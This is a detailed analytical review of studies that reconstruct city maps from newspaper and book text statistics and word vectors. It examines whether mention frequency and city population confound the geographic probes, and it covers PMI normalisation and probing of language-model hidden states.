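|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | Low | 33 | .239 | .16 | .30 |
| New York Times | Medium | 10 | .267 | .30 | .56 |
| New York Times | High | 7 | .587 | .37 | .67 |
| Wall Street Journal | Low | 40 | .493 | .14 | .28 |
| Wall Street Journal | Medium | 5 | .632 | .46 | .79 |
| Wall Street Journal | High | 5 | .657 | .46 | .79 |
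| Los Angeles Times | Low | 37 | .204 | .15 | .29 |
| Los Angeles Times | Medium | 10 | .579 | .30 | .56 |
| Los Angeles Times | High | 5 | .407 | .46 | .79 |

The paper concludes that the map is more accurate for cities with more mentions. The correlations mostly rise with frequency, but so does the average expected by chance. Only two of the nine groups exceed the threshold, one of them barely. The printed group sizes for the Los Angeles Times add up to 52 instead of 50. More text about a city may well make it easier to place, but these groups are too small to establish that.

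The most informative group is the Journal's 40 least-mentioned cities, with a correlation of .493. This group excludes New York, Washington, Boston and Philadelphia, which do the most to link coverage with the Northeast. Among the 40 cities, the logarithm of mentions correlates with eastward longitude at only about .21. The Journal's map therefore doesn't depend on a few famous eastern cities, although mention counts within the group still range from 2 to 148.

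The paper's comparison of regions also suggests that more coverage doesn't always mean more accuracy. Excluding Washington, whose name is highly ambiguous, western cities receive 32% of all city mentions in the Los Angeles Times and 22% in the New York Times. Yet the Los Angeles Times had the largest errors of the three newspapers for the West, and the smallest for the Northeast and Midwest. Louwerse and Zwaan compare this to a finding that people can be less accurate about the region they live in than about distant ones. Perhaps a local newspaper mentions nearby cities in so many different contexts that their shared location stands out less, though Louwerse and Zwaan don't test this.

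### The missing control

The paper does not report the partial correlation between the map and location with mention frequency held constant. Computing it with the formula above requires three correlations, a, b and c. The paper gives a, the correlation between a map axis and location, and b, the correlation between log mentions and location, can be calculated from its tables of coordinates and counts. The correlation between log mentions and the map axis, c, is unknown because the paper plots the map positions for the Journal without listing them and does not show those for the other newspapers.

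Even without c, a and b set a lower limit on the partial correlation. A regression that predicts longitude from both map position and log mentions explains at least as much variance as map position does alone, which is a². Log mentions alone explain b². Adding map position to log mentions must therefore explain at least a² − b² more, out of the 1 − b² that log mentions leave unexplained. This added share is the square of the partial correlation. So if a and b are positive and a is larger than b,

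partial correlation ≥ √((a² − b²) / (1 − b²))

The partial correlation reaches this minimum when c equals b/a. In that case, map position already contains everything that log mentions indicate about longitude.

The next table applies the bound to all six axes. The first column of numbers comes from the paper, and the other columns are new calculations from its tables, with longitude increasing towards the east.

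| Map axis | Map and location (a) | Log mentions and location (b) | Lowest possible partial correlation | Reliability at which it reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal, longitude | .607 | .33 | .54 | .30 |
| Journal, latitude | .322 | .24 | .22 | .56 |
| New York Times, longitude | .286 | .30 | Zero or below | – |
| New York Times, latitude | .403 | .25 | .32 | .40 |
| Los Angeles Times, longitude | .324 | .25 | .21 | .61 |
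| Los Angeles Times, latitude | .437 | .13 | .42 | .08 |

With 50 cities, a partial correlation must be at least about .28 to be significant at the 5% level. Three of the six axes, longitude in the Journal and latitude in the other two newspapers, are certain to reach that threshold. The Journal's longitude axis, the best result in the paper, keeps most of its strength whatever the value of c.

The correlations for latitude in the Journal and longitude in the Los Angeles Times are less secure. A c of about .25 would make either correlation nonsignificant, though it would lower them only slightly, to about .28. The partial correlation for the Journal's latitude would fall to .22 at worst, and only if c were about .75.

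The New York Times's east–west axis is the doubtful one. Log mentions predict longitude slightly better than the map does (.30 against .286), so the map might add nothing. But the partial correlation would reach zero only if c were about .95, which seems unlikely because the axis would then be almost purely a ranking by mentions. The original correlation was only just significant, though, and a c of about .06 would be enough to make it nonsignificant. Even if frequency is only weakly involved, this axis gives little support to the claim that newspapers encode longitude.

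Two cities have a large effect on these figures. Honolulu has 11 mentions in the New York Times and lies 35 degrees west of any other city on the list. Without it, the correlation between log mentions and longitude falls from .30 to about .21. Virginia Beach is on the east coast but has two mentions, and without it the correlation rises to about .42. Leaving out both gives about .34. Removing a city changes the map's whole layout, so the effect on the map's own correlation is unknown. If that correlation stayed at .286 without Honolulu, the lower limit would be about .20, which is still not significant.

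The Journal's longitude result is more robust. Without Virginia Beach, the correlation between log mentions and longitude in that newspaper rises to about .44, still well below the map's .607. If the map's correlation stayed at .607 without that city, the partial correlation would be at least .47.

Population is a less serious confound than the number of mentions. Its logarithm correlates with eastward longitude at about .21 and with latitude at about .10. Controlling for population alone would leave a correlation for longitude of at least .58 in the Journal and at least .20 in the New York Times.

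These limits apply to the mention counts, and salience itself may be more strongly related to location than the counts are. The last column of the table gives the highest reliability of log mentions at which salience could explain an axis completely. For longitude in the Journal it is .30, so at least 70% of the variance in log mentions would have to be error. That is possible with ambiguous names like "Washington" and samples this small, but the map would have to consist almost entirely of salience. For longitude in the Los Angeles Times it is .61. The limits also cover only a straight-line relation with log mentions.

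### How people judge the size of cities

Salience affects human judgments too. Louwerse and Zwaan asked 28 students in Memphis to mark the 50 cities on an empty square representing the United States and to estimate each city's population. The students' average positions correlated with longitude at .806 and latitude at .829, more strongly than those in any of the newspaper maps.

The paper reports that the students' estimates of population correlated with newspaper mentions at .667 to .687, but with true population at only .507. This suggests that people judge a city's size more by how often they hear of it than by its actual size.

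The figure of .507 doesn't match the paper's tables, though. Recalculating it from the printed estimates and populations gives .78. The correlation with New York Times mentions comes out at .685, as reported, if the printed estimate for Seattle (125,175) is missing a digit and should be about 1.25 million. The students' estimates therefore had a higher ordinary correlation with true population than with newspaper mentions.

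But New York and Los Angeles dominate those correlations, just as New York dominates the one between mentions and population. Ranking the cities gives them equal weight. With Seattle's estimate corrected, the students' ranking correlates with New York Times mentions at .84 and with true population at .56 (.78 and .54 with the printed estimate). So the paper's conclusion seems right for the order of the cities, even though the number it reports is probably wrong.

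San Jose, for example, has three times the population of Las Vegas (782,248 against 258,295), but the New York Times mentions Las Vegas three times as often (209 against 70). The students estimated that Las Vegas had 1.5 million people and San Jose had 460,000. Part of the discrepancy may arise because the study's population figures cover only the area within city limits, while students and journalists may think of a whole metropolitan area.

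The paper connects its population results to the recognition heuristic, a rule of thumb that Goldstein and Gigerenzer define in *Models of Ecological Rationality*. Under this rule, a person who recognizes only one of two objects infers that it has the higher value, in this case the larger population. The rule works only for people who know some of the names but not all. About two thirds of a small group of Americans correctly answered that San Diego is larger than San Antonio. All of the Germans asked got it right, and about half of them had never heard of San Antonio.

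In one experiment, 22 students in Chicago were shown pairs of large German cities and picked the larger city in each pair. When a student recognized only one of the two, they chose it 90% of the time on average. How often such choices are correct depends on the recognition validity, which is Goldstein and Gigerenzer's term for the share of pairs with one recognized city in which that city is larger. For German cities, it was about 80% among Chicago students.

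The rule works because newspapers cover large cities more, which makes people more likely to have heard of them. To measure both steps, Goldstein and Gigerenzer counted articles in the Chicago Tribune that mention German cities, and articles in the German weekly Die Zeit that mention American ones. They included every city with more than 100,000 inhabitants, and tested which of them 67 Chicago residents and 30 students in Salzburg recognized.

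| Correlation between | German cities, Chicago Tribune | American cities, Die Zeit |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions and population | .70 | .72 |
| Mentions and recognition | .79 | .86 |
| Recognition and population | .60 | .66 |

Recognition correlates more strongly with newspaper coverage than with population. San Jose is an example here too, as a large city that gets little coverage and that few people recognize. With mentions held constant, these figures give a partial correlation between recognition and population of only about .11 for the German cities and .12 for the American ones. (The second is approximate because the paper used the rank order of the American cities' populations for one of the three correlations.) Nearly all of the relationship between recognition and a foreign city's population could therefore come from how often newspapers mention the city.

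Researchers disagree about whether people ignore everything else when they recognize only one name. *The Simple Life* describes a series of studies that challenged the heuristic, beginning with one by Oppenheimer in 2003. Richter and Spaeth, in *Recognition is used as one cue among others in judgment and decision making*, found that people combine recognition with other knowledge, including in the city-size task. The link between coverage and judged size requires only that recognition has some influence, so it doesn't depend on this dispute.

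A similar link for location would require people to associate fame with a particular direction, and neither study tested whether they do. Fame alone would put all 50 cities on one line, and the students' map was much too accurate for that.

### Cities in China and the Middle East

*The Chinese Route Argument* applied the same method to two other regions. Louwerse and colleagues used 165 Chinese books on subjects such as history, philosophy and economics, and a collection of Arabic books and news. They chose 50 large cities in each region but left two Chinese cities off the map because they could not compute cosines for them.

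| Correlation | China | Middle East |
|---|---|---|
| Map and latitude | .64 | .41 |
| Map and longitude | .33 | .57 |
| Both together | .57 | .53 |
| Mentions and population | .47 | .61 |

These maps are about as good as the best of the three American ones, and they come from different languages and mostly books instead of newspapers. In both regions the first axis matched latitude and the second longitude, the reverse of the American result. Multidimensional scaling doesn't label its axes, so this isn't an error, but it means the researchers decided which axis to compare with which coordinate after seeing the layout.

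The study did not control for mention frequency or population. The earlier random pairings show that the maps fit better than chance, but they can't rule out salience as the reason. Shuffling the cities also breaks any link between frequency and location, so a map based only on frequency could pass the same test. The lower limit from the American case isn't available either, because Louwerse and colleagues do not list mention counts for individual cities.

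The printed map positions for the Middle East suggest a cue other than salience. Although the text names only Arabic-speaking countries, 19 of the 50 cities in the table are Iranian. On the axis that matches longitude, all 19 have positive values and the other 31 cities have negative ones. Iran lies east of most of the other places, so this division alone produces a good part of the correlation of .57. Among the Iranian cities, the axis has almost no correlation with longitude (about −.07). Arabic texts probably discuss Iranian cities together and in different terms from Arab ones, which would separate the two groups however often each city is mentioned. Controlling for frequency might therefore leave this axis intact, but the axis would still give very little information about where a city lies within Iran.

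## Predicting word frequency and city population from word vectors

In all three newspapers, cities with more mentions tend to lie farther east and north. A probe can use that correlation only if salience can be predicted from the vectors, which is the second of the three conditions for a confound. There is good evidence that word frequency can be predicted from static vectors, but the evidence on population is more mixed.

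### How frequency gets into static vectors

Word2vec, a widely used program for making static vectors, starts every word's vector near the origin (the point where all the numbers are zero) and adjusts it each time the word appears in training. Common words therefore get more adjustments than rare ones. Gong, He and colleagues (2018) found in *FRAGE* that the vectors of common words move twice as far on average, which leaves rare words close to the origin. The length of a word's vector is thus a rough guide to its frequency.

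Cosine similarity ignores vector length, but a vector's direction also carries information about word frequency. Gong and colleagues classed the most frequent 20% of the vocabulary as common and the rest as rare, then looked up nearest neighbours by cosine similarity. More than 90% of the neighbours of rare words were also rare, which is only somewhat above the 80% expected by chance. Their examples are stronger evidence. The nearest neighbours of "Peking" included "quickest", "multicellular" and "epigenetic", while "Beijing" and "China" were far away. When they reduced the vectors to two dimensions, common and rare words also fell in different regions.

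In the news corpus, the cutoff for rare words was roughly one occurrence in ten million words, or 10,000 occurrences in a corpus of 100 billion, and many place names fall below it.

Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, located frequency more precisely using principal components, the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In each of the six sets of English word vectors they examined, the vectors share a common part, their average, which is between a sixth and a half as long as a typical vector. After subtracting this average, they found that about ten of the 300 directions account for noticeably more variation than the rest. A word's position along the first two tracks its frequency, but they show this only in a plot and give no correlation coefficient, so the strength of the relation is unclear.

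Word vectors in language models also vary with frequency, though not always in the same direction. *An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space* (2021) reports that words of similar frequency form clusters in multilingual BERT, with rare words near the origin and frequent ones far from it. In the English version of BERT, frequent words lie near the origin instead. *Richer Countries and Richer Representations* (2022) found that more frequent country names have vectors that are less similar, on average, to those of other countries, even when all the names appear in identical sentences. Frequency also explained 38% of the variance in how many pieces BERT splits a country's name into, so a probe on hidden states might pick up some frequency information just from how a name is split.

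### Removing the leading components

Mu and Viswanath propose a correction that subtracts the average vector from every word vector, then removes each vector's projection onto the first few principal components, about one for every 100 dimensions. They removed three components from word2vec and two from GloVe, another set of static vectors.

They then compared the cosines between words with people's ratings of how similar the words are. Across seven collections of ratings and both sets of vectors, the correlation, on a scale of 100, rose in 13 of 14 comparisons, by 1.7 points on average. It fell only for GloVe on the oldest collection, from 77.0 to 74.4. It rose most for GloVe on a collection of rare words, from 46.4 to 52.0, as one would expect if frequency had been obscuring their meaning. But these correlations don't measure how much frequency information remains.

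Gong and colleagues instead changed how the vectors are trained. They trained a classifier to tell common words from rare ones, and trained the vectors both to do their main task and to make the classifier fail. The new vectors did better than the originals in word similarity, language modelling, translation and text classification. But the classifier only separates two groups, so if most of the cities in a study are in the rare group, the vectors could still show which are mentioned more often.

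Neither paper probed for location, but the first method would be an easy way to test whether a map depends on word frequency. Subtracting the average vector makes no difference to an ordinary linear probe, because the constant b absorbs it. Removing two or three components keeps nearly all of the information available to the probe. If the probe's score hardly changes, it wasn't relying on the frequency information in those directions. A lower score would be harder to interpret, since the same components may also encode geography. The components are also computed from the whole vocabulary, from "the" to obscure surnames, and frequency among city names alone may correspond to other directions. LEACE, fitted to the cities' own mention counts, would target their frequency more directly.

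### Population and coordinates from the same vectors

If vectors contain salience, a regression might also recover population from them. Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, tried this with 260 countries and 1,645 cities, using word2vec vectors of 1,000 numbers. They trained a separate logistic regression for each of several hundred attributes, including coordinates, income and population. For each held-out country, they counted how many places its predicted value was from its true rank in the full list of countries. The score is the median of these rank errors, divided by the length of the list and averaged over related attributes, so 0 is best. The baseline predicts the average value for every country.

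Konkol, Brychcín and colleagues (2017), in *Geographical Evaluation of Word Embeddings*, predicted only coordinates. They fitted a linear map from word vectors to positions on the globe using 124 well-known cities and tested it on 316 others. LSA did best of the 16 sets of vectors they compared.

Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) make the closest comparison of the two targets in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* They trained two kinds of probe, a linear regression and a small neural network, to predict the coordinates and population of 3,527 cities with at least 100,000 people and of 249 countries and territories. A probe's score is the proportion by which its error is lower than that of a control probe trained on shuffled targets. The last four rows of the table give their results for word2vec, after the scores from Gupta and colleagues and Konkol and colleagues.

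| Places | Measure | Coordinates | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 260 countries | Rank error | .07 (baseline .30) | .25 (baseline .42) |
| 440 cities | Mean distance error, best vectors | 1,437 km (random placement 10,007 km) | Not tested |
| 3,527 cities, linear probe | Error reduction | .50 | .63 |
| 3,527 cities, neural network | Error reduction | .67 | .51 |
| 249 countries, linear probe | Error reduction | .40 | −.24 |
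| 249 countries, neural network | Error reduction | .57 | .62 |

The rank error of .25 for population is not evidence that population can be predicted from the vectors. It is clearly lower than the baseline's error only because the baseline, which guesses the average population for every country, is unusually poor. A few very large countries such as China and India pull the average far above the population of most countries, so this guess puts nearly every country too high in the list. Guessing the median country every time would give a rank error of about .25, the same as the regression's, because half of all countries lie within a quarter of the list's length of the middle. The numeric codes that an international standard assigns to countries, which are close to arbitrary, scored .26.

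Gupta and colleagues' result for country population isn't good evidence against predicting population from word vectors either. They rescaled each attribute to run from 0 to 1 without taking logarithms, which puts most countries' populations so close to zero that small errors can scramble their order. They also offer a substantive explanation: people write about how rich or developed a country is, but its total size is less informative about conditions there. Gross domestic product (GDP) per person had a rank error of .11, compared with .22 for total GDP.

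Predictions of coordinates did far better than any constant guess. For cities, distances calculated from the predicted coordinates correlated with true distances at .88. Gupta and colleagues don't list a separate score for city population.

Liétard and colleagues provide better evidence that population can be predicted from word vectors. With some 2,800 training cities and 300 numbers per vector, a linear probe trained on shuffled populations should do only slightly worse than a constant guess, so reducing the constant guess's error by .63 is a real success. This figure can't be compared directly with the .50 for coordinates, because it is based on squared errors and the .50 on distances in kilometres. Halving every distance would cut the squared errors by .75, so coordinates were probably easier to predict than population. Very large cities may account for much of the population score, since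 squared errors give them the most weight.

For countries, the linear probe had a 24% larger error than the control. The neural network, using the same vectors and countries, had a 62% smaller error than the control. A linear probe can therefore fail even when the vectors contain the information, because it had too few examples or because the relation is not a straight line.

In their city study, Konkol and colleagues found no clear relation between how often a city's name occurs in Wikipedia and the error in its predicted position. The worst errors were for cities that share a name with someone more famous, such as Kobe (the basketball player Kobe Bryant) and Bismarck (the German chancellor). But they left out city names of more than one word and apparently also those outside Wikipedia's 10,000 most common words, so very obscure places were missing. They also rescaled all vectors to the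 same length before fitting the map, so vector length, the simplest cue to frequency, can't have contributed to their results.

### The withdrawn analysis of 100 cities

The first version of *World Properties without World Models*, from March 2026, reported a much sharper contrast between location and population. Barenholtz trained probes on 300-dimensional static vectors for 80 cities and tested them on 20 more. The R² was .66 to .87 for coordinates, but −2.96 and −1.77 for log population. The paper used population as a negative control, which the probe should fail to recover if its success with location is selective. The current version says that it removes an earlier version's analysis of 272 cities and that the probes behind all of its results now include an intercept (the constant b in the probe's formula).

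An R² of −2.96 means that the probe's squared errors were nearly four times as large as if it had guessed the test cities' average every time. A probe that learned nothing and guessed the average of the 80 training cities for each of the 20 test cities would typically score about −.07, because the two averages differ slightly. To score −2.96, a probe's predictions must vary widely without matching the true values, or be consistently too high or too low.

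A small sample can cause the first problem. With 300 numbers per city and only 80 cities, a linear probe can match the training populations exactly, including whatever is accidental about them. If population were unrelated to the vectors and the 300 numbers varied independently, an exact fit with the smallest possible weights would score about −.4 on new cities. With 100 independent numbers, it would score about −4. Word vectors have fewer effective dimensions than their length suggests, since much of their variation lies in a few directions, so strongly negative scores are possible. Konkol and colleagues warn that their fit is highly prone to overfitting because they have about as many cities as dimensions. Ridge regression reduces overfitting by penalising large weights, but 80 cities are not many for choosing the right penalty. A probe for coordinates could still score well if the vectors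 contain a strong enough signal for location.

A missing intercept can cause the second problem. Suppose the natural logarithm of the cities' populations averages 14.5, which is about two million people, with a standard deviation of 1. Without the intercept b, the probe has to produce the 14.5 from the vectors. It can use the part that all word vectors share, but a penalty on large weights pulls its predictions towards zero. If they end up 12% too low and are otherwise no better than a constant guess, R² is about −3. The same percentage error would barely affect the scores for coordinates. If latitudes average 25° with a standard deviation of 25°, a 12% shift is only 3°, which lowers R² by about .01. So a missing intercept could produce good scores for location and terrible ones for population even if the vectors held a fair amount of information about both.

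Neither explanation is established. The formula for the probe in the first version includes an intercept, and the later remark doesn't state that the earlier results lacked one. The first version includes a warning about its sample size. It also describes repeating the analysis over ten different splits of the cities, but reports the results only for latitude, longitude and temperature, so it is unclear how much the population score depended on which 20 cities were used for testing. The correlation between predicted and true populations would help distinguish the two explanations, because it doesn't change if every prediction is too low by the same amount.

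Even a sound negative result for population would not rule out mention frequency as a confound. Without New York, population and mentions in the New York Times correlate at only .40. If the vectors contained mention frequency perfectly and nothing else about a city's size, the best linear prediction of population would have an R² of only .16, which a probe with 80 training cities could easily miss. A more direct negative control would use the same vectors, split and kind of probe to predict the logarithm of each city's mention count. If that failed with a sample large enough to detect a moderate relation, it would be much harder to attribute the map to frequency.

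### Population directions in language models

In language models, researchers can also test whether a direction that encodes population affects what the model does. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) asked Llama 2 questions such as "What is the population of Akhisar?", covering six numeric properties with 1,000 entities each. They recorded the model's answers and its hidden states at the entity's name, then used partial least squares to find a few directions in the hidden states that vary most closely with the answers. These directions predicted the answers with an R² of at least .79 for five of the properties, including population, latitude and longitude, and .43 for elevation.

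These scores measure how well the hidden states predict the model's own answer, which may be wrong. The word "population" comes before the name in the question, so the model may already be computing its answer when it reaches the name. In probing for world maps, the model is often given the name alone, and its hidden states may not encode population in the same way.

To test whether a direction in the hidden states affects the output, Heinzerling and Inui shifted the states along it in small steps and asked the question again. For the German town of Zittau, the unedited model gave a population of 40,000. Shifting one way lowered the answer in stages to 12,000, while shifting the other way raised it to 1.3 billion and then 7.5 billion, the populations of China and of the world. For population in general, the rank correlation between the size of the shift and the answer was .65 in the 13-billion-parameter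 model, compared with .84 for birth year and .55 for longitude.

They also checked whether a shift along the direction for one property changes answers about the others.

| Model | Mean effect on the targeted property | Mean effect on other properties |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | .65 | .53 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | .85 | .58 |

The side effects are large, especially compared with the main effect in the smaller model. This fits Takagi and colleagues' finding that probes for latitude also pick up population, and vice versa.

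The side effects could also arise without salience. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the smaller model may have a shared scale from small numbers to large ones, which it translates into years, people or degrees depending on the question. The properties are also related in reality. For example, more people live in the northern hemisphere, so some overlap between population and latitude would be accurate. The study includes only entities in the top tenth for popularity, measured by a combination of article length and number of links in Wikidata, so it can't show how hidden states differ between famous and obscure places.

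### Training frequency and linear structure

How often a fact appears in a model's training data affects how linearly the model represents it. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied relations such as the one between a country and its largest city. For each relation, they used eight examples to build a single linear map from the hidden state of the subject (the country) to the hidden state of the answer (the city). They judged the map by how reliably they could use it to edit the subject's hidden state so that the model gave a different answer they had chosen.

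In the OLMo models, whose training text is public, this success rate correlated at .82 with how often a relation's subjects and answers occur together in training. It correlated less with the frequency of the subjects alone (.66) or the answers alone (.59). Relations tended to become almost perfectly linear once their subject-answer pairs had occurred together about 1,000 times on average in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, and about 4,000 times in the 1-billion-parameter one. The stage of training at which a relation passed this threshold made little difference.

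Here, frequency moderates accuracy. If the link between towns and their countries follows the same pattern, a town's country will be easier to read when the two names often appear together, and a coordinate probe will place the town more accurately. This would fit Godey and colleagues' finding that probe errors are smaller in countries with more frequent names.

Merullo and colleagues also used measures of how well the linear map works to estimate how often a term occurs in the training text. For answers from held-out relations, about 70% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count. The average error was a factor of about 8, compared with about 67 when they used only the model's accuracy and its confidence in the right answer. Individual estimates can be far off. "Princess Diana" occurs 27,094 times in the training text of GPT-J, another language model. The estimate was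 5,826 when the question was about Prince William's mother and 131 when it was about Prince Harry's.

So a model's internal states contain information about frequency, but this isn't evidence of a frequency direction that a coordinate probe could use. The estimates come from experiments on whole relations, while a linear probe uses only the numbers in one hidden state. A simpler signal, such as a feature that marks a name as familiar, could be more useful to a probe. It might separate well-covered regions from neglected ones, but it would give little information about the order of places within either group. Training a linear probe to predict the logarithm of mention counts from the hidden states of place names would test directly for a frequency direction. OLMo would suit this test because Merullo and colleagues have released a tool for counting terms in its training text.

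## Maps built from texts with controlled co-occurrence

Statistical controls are only as good as their measure of salience. Researchers can avoid that problem by changing the text. They can write a corpus that mentions every place equally often, or edit the counts so that two names occur together no more often than chance, and then rebuild the map. If the map keeps its shape, it didn't depend on what they removed.

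### A map of Middle-earth

An earlier study, *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language* (Louwerse and Benesh, 2012), built a map of an invented world from a very small corpus, Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings* and *The Hobbit*. Co-occurrences of city names in these books predicted the cities' locations on the map of Middle-earth. People who read the books and people who memorized a map gave very similar estimates of the locations. The estimates computed from the text were closer to those of the readers than to those of the map group.

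The study's abstract reports no control for how often each name occurs. The "statistical linguistic frequencies" it mentions are counts of names occurring together. Salience could affect the map, because the main story moves from the Shire in the northwest to Mordor in the southeast, and places along the way may get more or less attention as it goes on. The journey also gives the map a legitimate basis, because neighbouring places on the route tend to appear in the same chapters. Researchers can't separate the two explanations using the novels alone.

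### Artificial sentences about 20 cities

In *Reconstructing Maps from Text*, Avery, Goldstone and Jones (2020) wrote their own corpora to control co-occurrence. They drew three maps, each with 20 cities labelled A to T. The cities were scattered at random on one map, grouped in clusters on another and arranged in a circle on the third. For each map, they wrote a three-word statement about every ordered pair of cities, such as "A north_of B", for a total of 380 statements. In a second set, they stated only whether two cities were near (closer together than the average pair) or far (farther apart than the average pair).

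Each corpus contained 10,000 statements, sampled in one of two ways. Under uniform sampling, every statement occurred equally often, about 26 times. Under distance-based sampling, statements about nearby cities occurred more often. (The printed formula gives distant pairs the higher probability, but the text repeatedly describes the opposite, so the formula is probably a misprint.)

They then trained four standard models on each corpus: LSA, GloVe, a version of word2vec called CBOW, and positive PMI. Positive PMI scores pairs of names directly by pointwise mutual information and replaces negative scores with zero. As in the newspaper study, they used multidimensional scaling to turn the similarities into a map and bidimensional regression to compare it with the true map. The table summarizes the six correlations for each model and type of sampling.

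| Model | Uniform: range | Uniform: average | Distance-based: range | Distance-based: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSA | .20 to .41 | .27 | .09 to .87 | .67 |
| CBOW | .11 to .77 | .32 | .67 to .99 | .83 |
| GloVe | .06 to .77 | .31 | .88 to 1.00 | .95 |
| Positive PMI | .11 to .47 | .30 | .96 to 1.00 | .98 |

With uniform sampling, only two of the 24 maps significantly matched the original. Both came from the clustered map with compass directions, and even there GloVe did not separate the clusters well. The average correlations of about .3 are no better than chance. This version of bidimensional regression can stretch and skew a map as well as rotate it, so two unrelated sets of 20 normally scattered points would correlate at about .31 on average. With distance-based sampling, 23 of the 24 maps were significant. The exception was LSA on the circular map with near/far statements, at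 .09.

Distance-based sampling also changes how often each city is mentioned. A city in the middle of a cluster belongs to more close pairs than an isolated one, so its name occurs more often. But this can't explain the success of the maps, because one number per city is not enough to place 20 cities on a plane. Also, if the cities on the circular map are evenly spaced, they all have the same expected number of mentions, yet GloVe and positive PMI scored 1.00 on that map.

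The models fail under uniform sampling, even though every sentence states a direction or a distance, because they learn mainly from pairs of words and largely ignore their order. For every "A north_of B" there is a "B south_of A", so each city occurs equally often with "north_of" and "south_of", wherever it lies on the map. The location is in the combination of all three words. This result supports an argument by Louwerse and colleagues. They doubted that explicit directions could explain their Chinese and Arabic maps, because LSA is not very sensitive to such directions.

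### A model that stores every sentence

In their second study, Avery and colleagues used a version of the Instance Theory of Semantics, a model that keeps the three-word combinations. It stores each statement as a separate memory and computes similarities only when queried. To compare cities A and B, their version goes through every other word C in the corpus. It retrieves whatever occurs with both A and C and whatever occurs with both B and C, then computes the cosine between the two results. The sum of these cosines is the similarity of A and B.

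Suppose A and B are near each other and both are far from C. The statements linking A to C and B to C then contain the same word, "far_from", which raises the similarity of A and B. The statements linking A to B and C to B contain different words, "near_to" and "far_from", which lowers the similarity of A and C.

All 12 maps from this model were significant. The correlations averaged .92 with uniform sampling (range .83 to 1.00) and .94 with distance-based sampling (range .84 to 1.00). In the uniform corpora, every city had the same number of mentions and every pair of cities occurred together equally often, so neither salience nor direct co-occurrence can account for those maps.

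This proves that such a map is possible but provides little evidence about newspapers. Journalists rarely state the direction from one city to another, let alone for every pair on a list. Avery and colleagues also adapted the model's retrieval process for this task and didn't test it on ordinary text.

### Dividing out mention frequency

In real text, two famous cities may appear together in many paragraphs even if they are far apart, so differences in fame can hide the geography in raw counts. Recchia and Louwerse corrected for this in their work on American cities with pointwise mutual information (PMI). Suppose a corpus has a million paragraphs, two cities appear in 1,000 paragraphs each, and 8 paragraphs mention both. If the names were independent, we would expect 1,000 × 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 1 paragraph to mention both. The actual number is eight times as high, so their PMI is log₂ 8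 = 3. The table shows variations on this example.

| Case | City A | City B | Shared | Expected by chance | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 1,000 | 8 | 1 | 3.0 |
| A ten times as famous, same contexts | 10,000 | 1,000 | 80 | 10 | 3.0 |
| A ten times as famous, unrelated contexts | 10,000 | 1,000 | 8 | 10 | −0.3 |
| Both obscure, one shared paragraph | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.0001 | 13.3 |
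| Both obscure, no shared paragraph | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.0001 | −∞ |

The second row shows the ideal case, in which City A's additional mentions resemble the old ones. In the third row, the additional mentions come from a different use of the name, such as "Washington" for the federal government, and City A now seems unrelated to its neighbour.

The last two rows show the problem of sparse counts. If two obscure cities are eight times as likely to occur together as chance would predict, a corpus of this size would contain 0.0008 shared paragraphs on average. The true PMI is 3, but almost every such corpus would have no shared paragraphs, which makes the estimate minus infinity, and a single shared paragraph would make it 13.3. *A Statistical Inference Framework for PMI Estimation and SGNS Word Embeddings* (2026) cites research in which PMI gave inflated scores to rare pairs.

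The usual remedies can bring frequency back in other ways. Positive PMI replaces negative scores, including minus infinity, with zero. An obscure city therefore scores zero with nearly every word, and the number of its nonzero scores is a clue to how often it occurs. *Why So Down?* (2019) notes that positive PMI works well in practice, although it is unclear what is lost by discarding the negative values.

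Another remedy, described in *Dirichlet-Smoothed Word Embeddings for Low-Resource Settings* (2020), treats rare context words as more common than they are, which lowers their scores. A common version raises each context word's count to the power of .75 before converting counts to probabilities. With that version, the score becomes

PMI + .25 · log₂ P(c) + a constant

where P(c) is the frequency of the context word c. Each tenfold increase in that word's frequency therefore adds .83 to the score. If the context words include city names, two pairs of cities with the same true association get different scores because one includes a more famous name. A third remedy multiplies PMI by a discount that shrinks it towards zero, more so for rare words, which makes obscure cities look less related to everything.

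GloVe fits a constant for each word alongside its vector, and *Why So Down?* reports that these constants correlate strongly with the logarithm of word counts. So GloVe can store much of a word's frequency outside its vector. But it gives more weight to pairs of words that often occur together and ignores pairs that never do, so it has less information about rare names.

Some normalized measures do track distance in real text. *Onomastics 2.0* (2013), a study of names that share contexts, compared several measures of similarity between cities in Wikipedia. It reports a high correlation with geographical distance for cosine similarity and for the Jaccard coefficient (what two items have in common divided by everything that either has), and no correlation for the other measures. However, the study averaged distances over groups of pairs with similar scores, which hides most of the scatter among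 individual pairs.

### Maps and timelines from distance alone

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, worked out what vectors would look like if co-occurrence depended only on mention frequency and distance. Their assumption is

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y) · C(distance between x and y)

for some function C. They call this translation symmetry, because shifting both items by the same amount changes nothing. January and March, for example, would be as closely associated as July and September. If both sides are divided by P(x) · P(y), the two mention frequencies cancel and only C remains.

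In place of PMI they use a close approximation that stays within fixed limits:

M = 2(R − 1) / (R + 1)

Here R is the joint frequency divided by the frequency expected by chance. An R of 8 gives an M of 1.56. For the two obscure cities in the example above, M would be almost exactly 2 with one shared paragraph and −2 with none. M is never infinite, but a single paragraph can still move a rare name's score from one extreme to the other.

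Some of the same researchers showed earlier that word2vec approximately learns the strongest patterns in the table of M values for all pairs of words. For the 12 months, each row is the previous row shifted by one place. The strongest patterns in such a table are waves, and the first two are a sine and a cosine that complete one cycle per year. Plotting each month by its values on these two waves puts the months in a circle.

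Years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve. The first pattern runs broadly from early to late, the second separates the middle of the period from its two ends, and patterns that oscillate faster add ripples to the curve. For places, the strongest patterns change slowly across the map.

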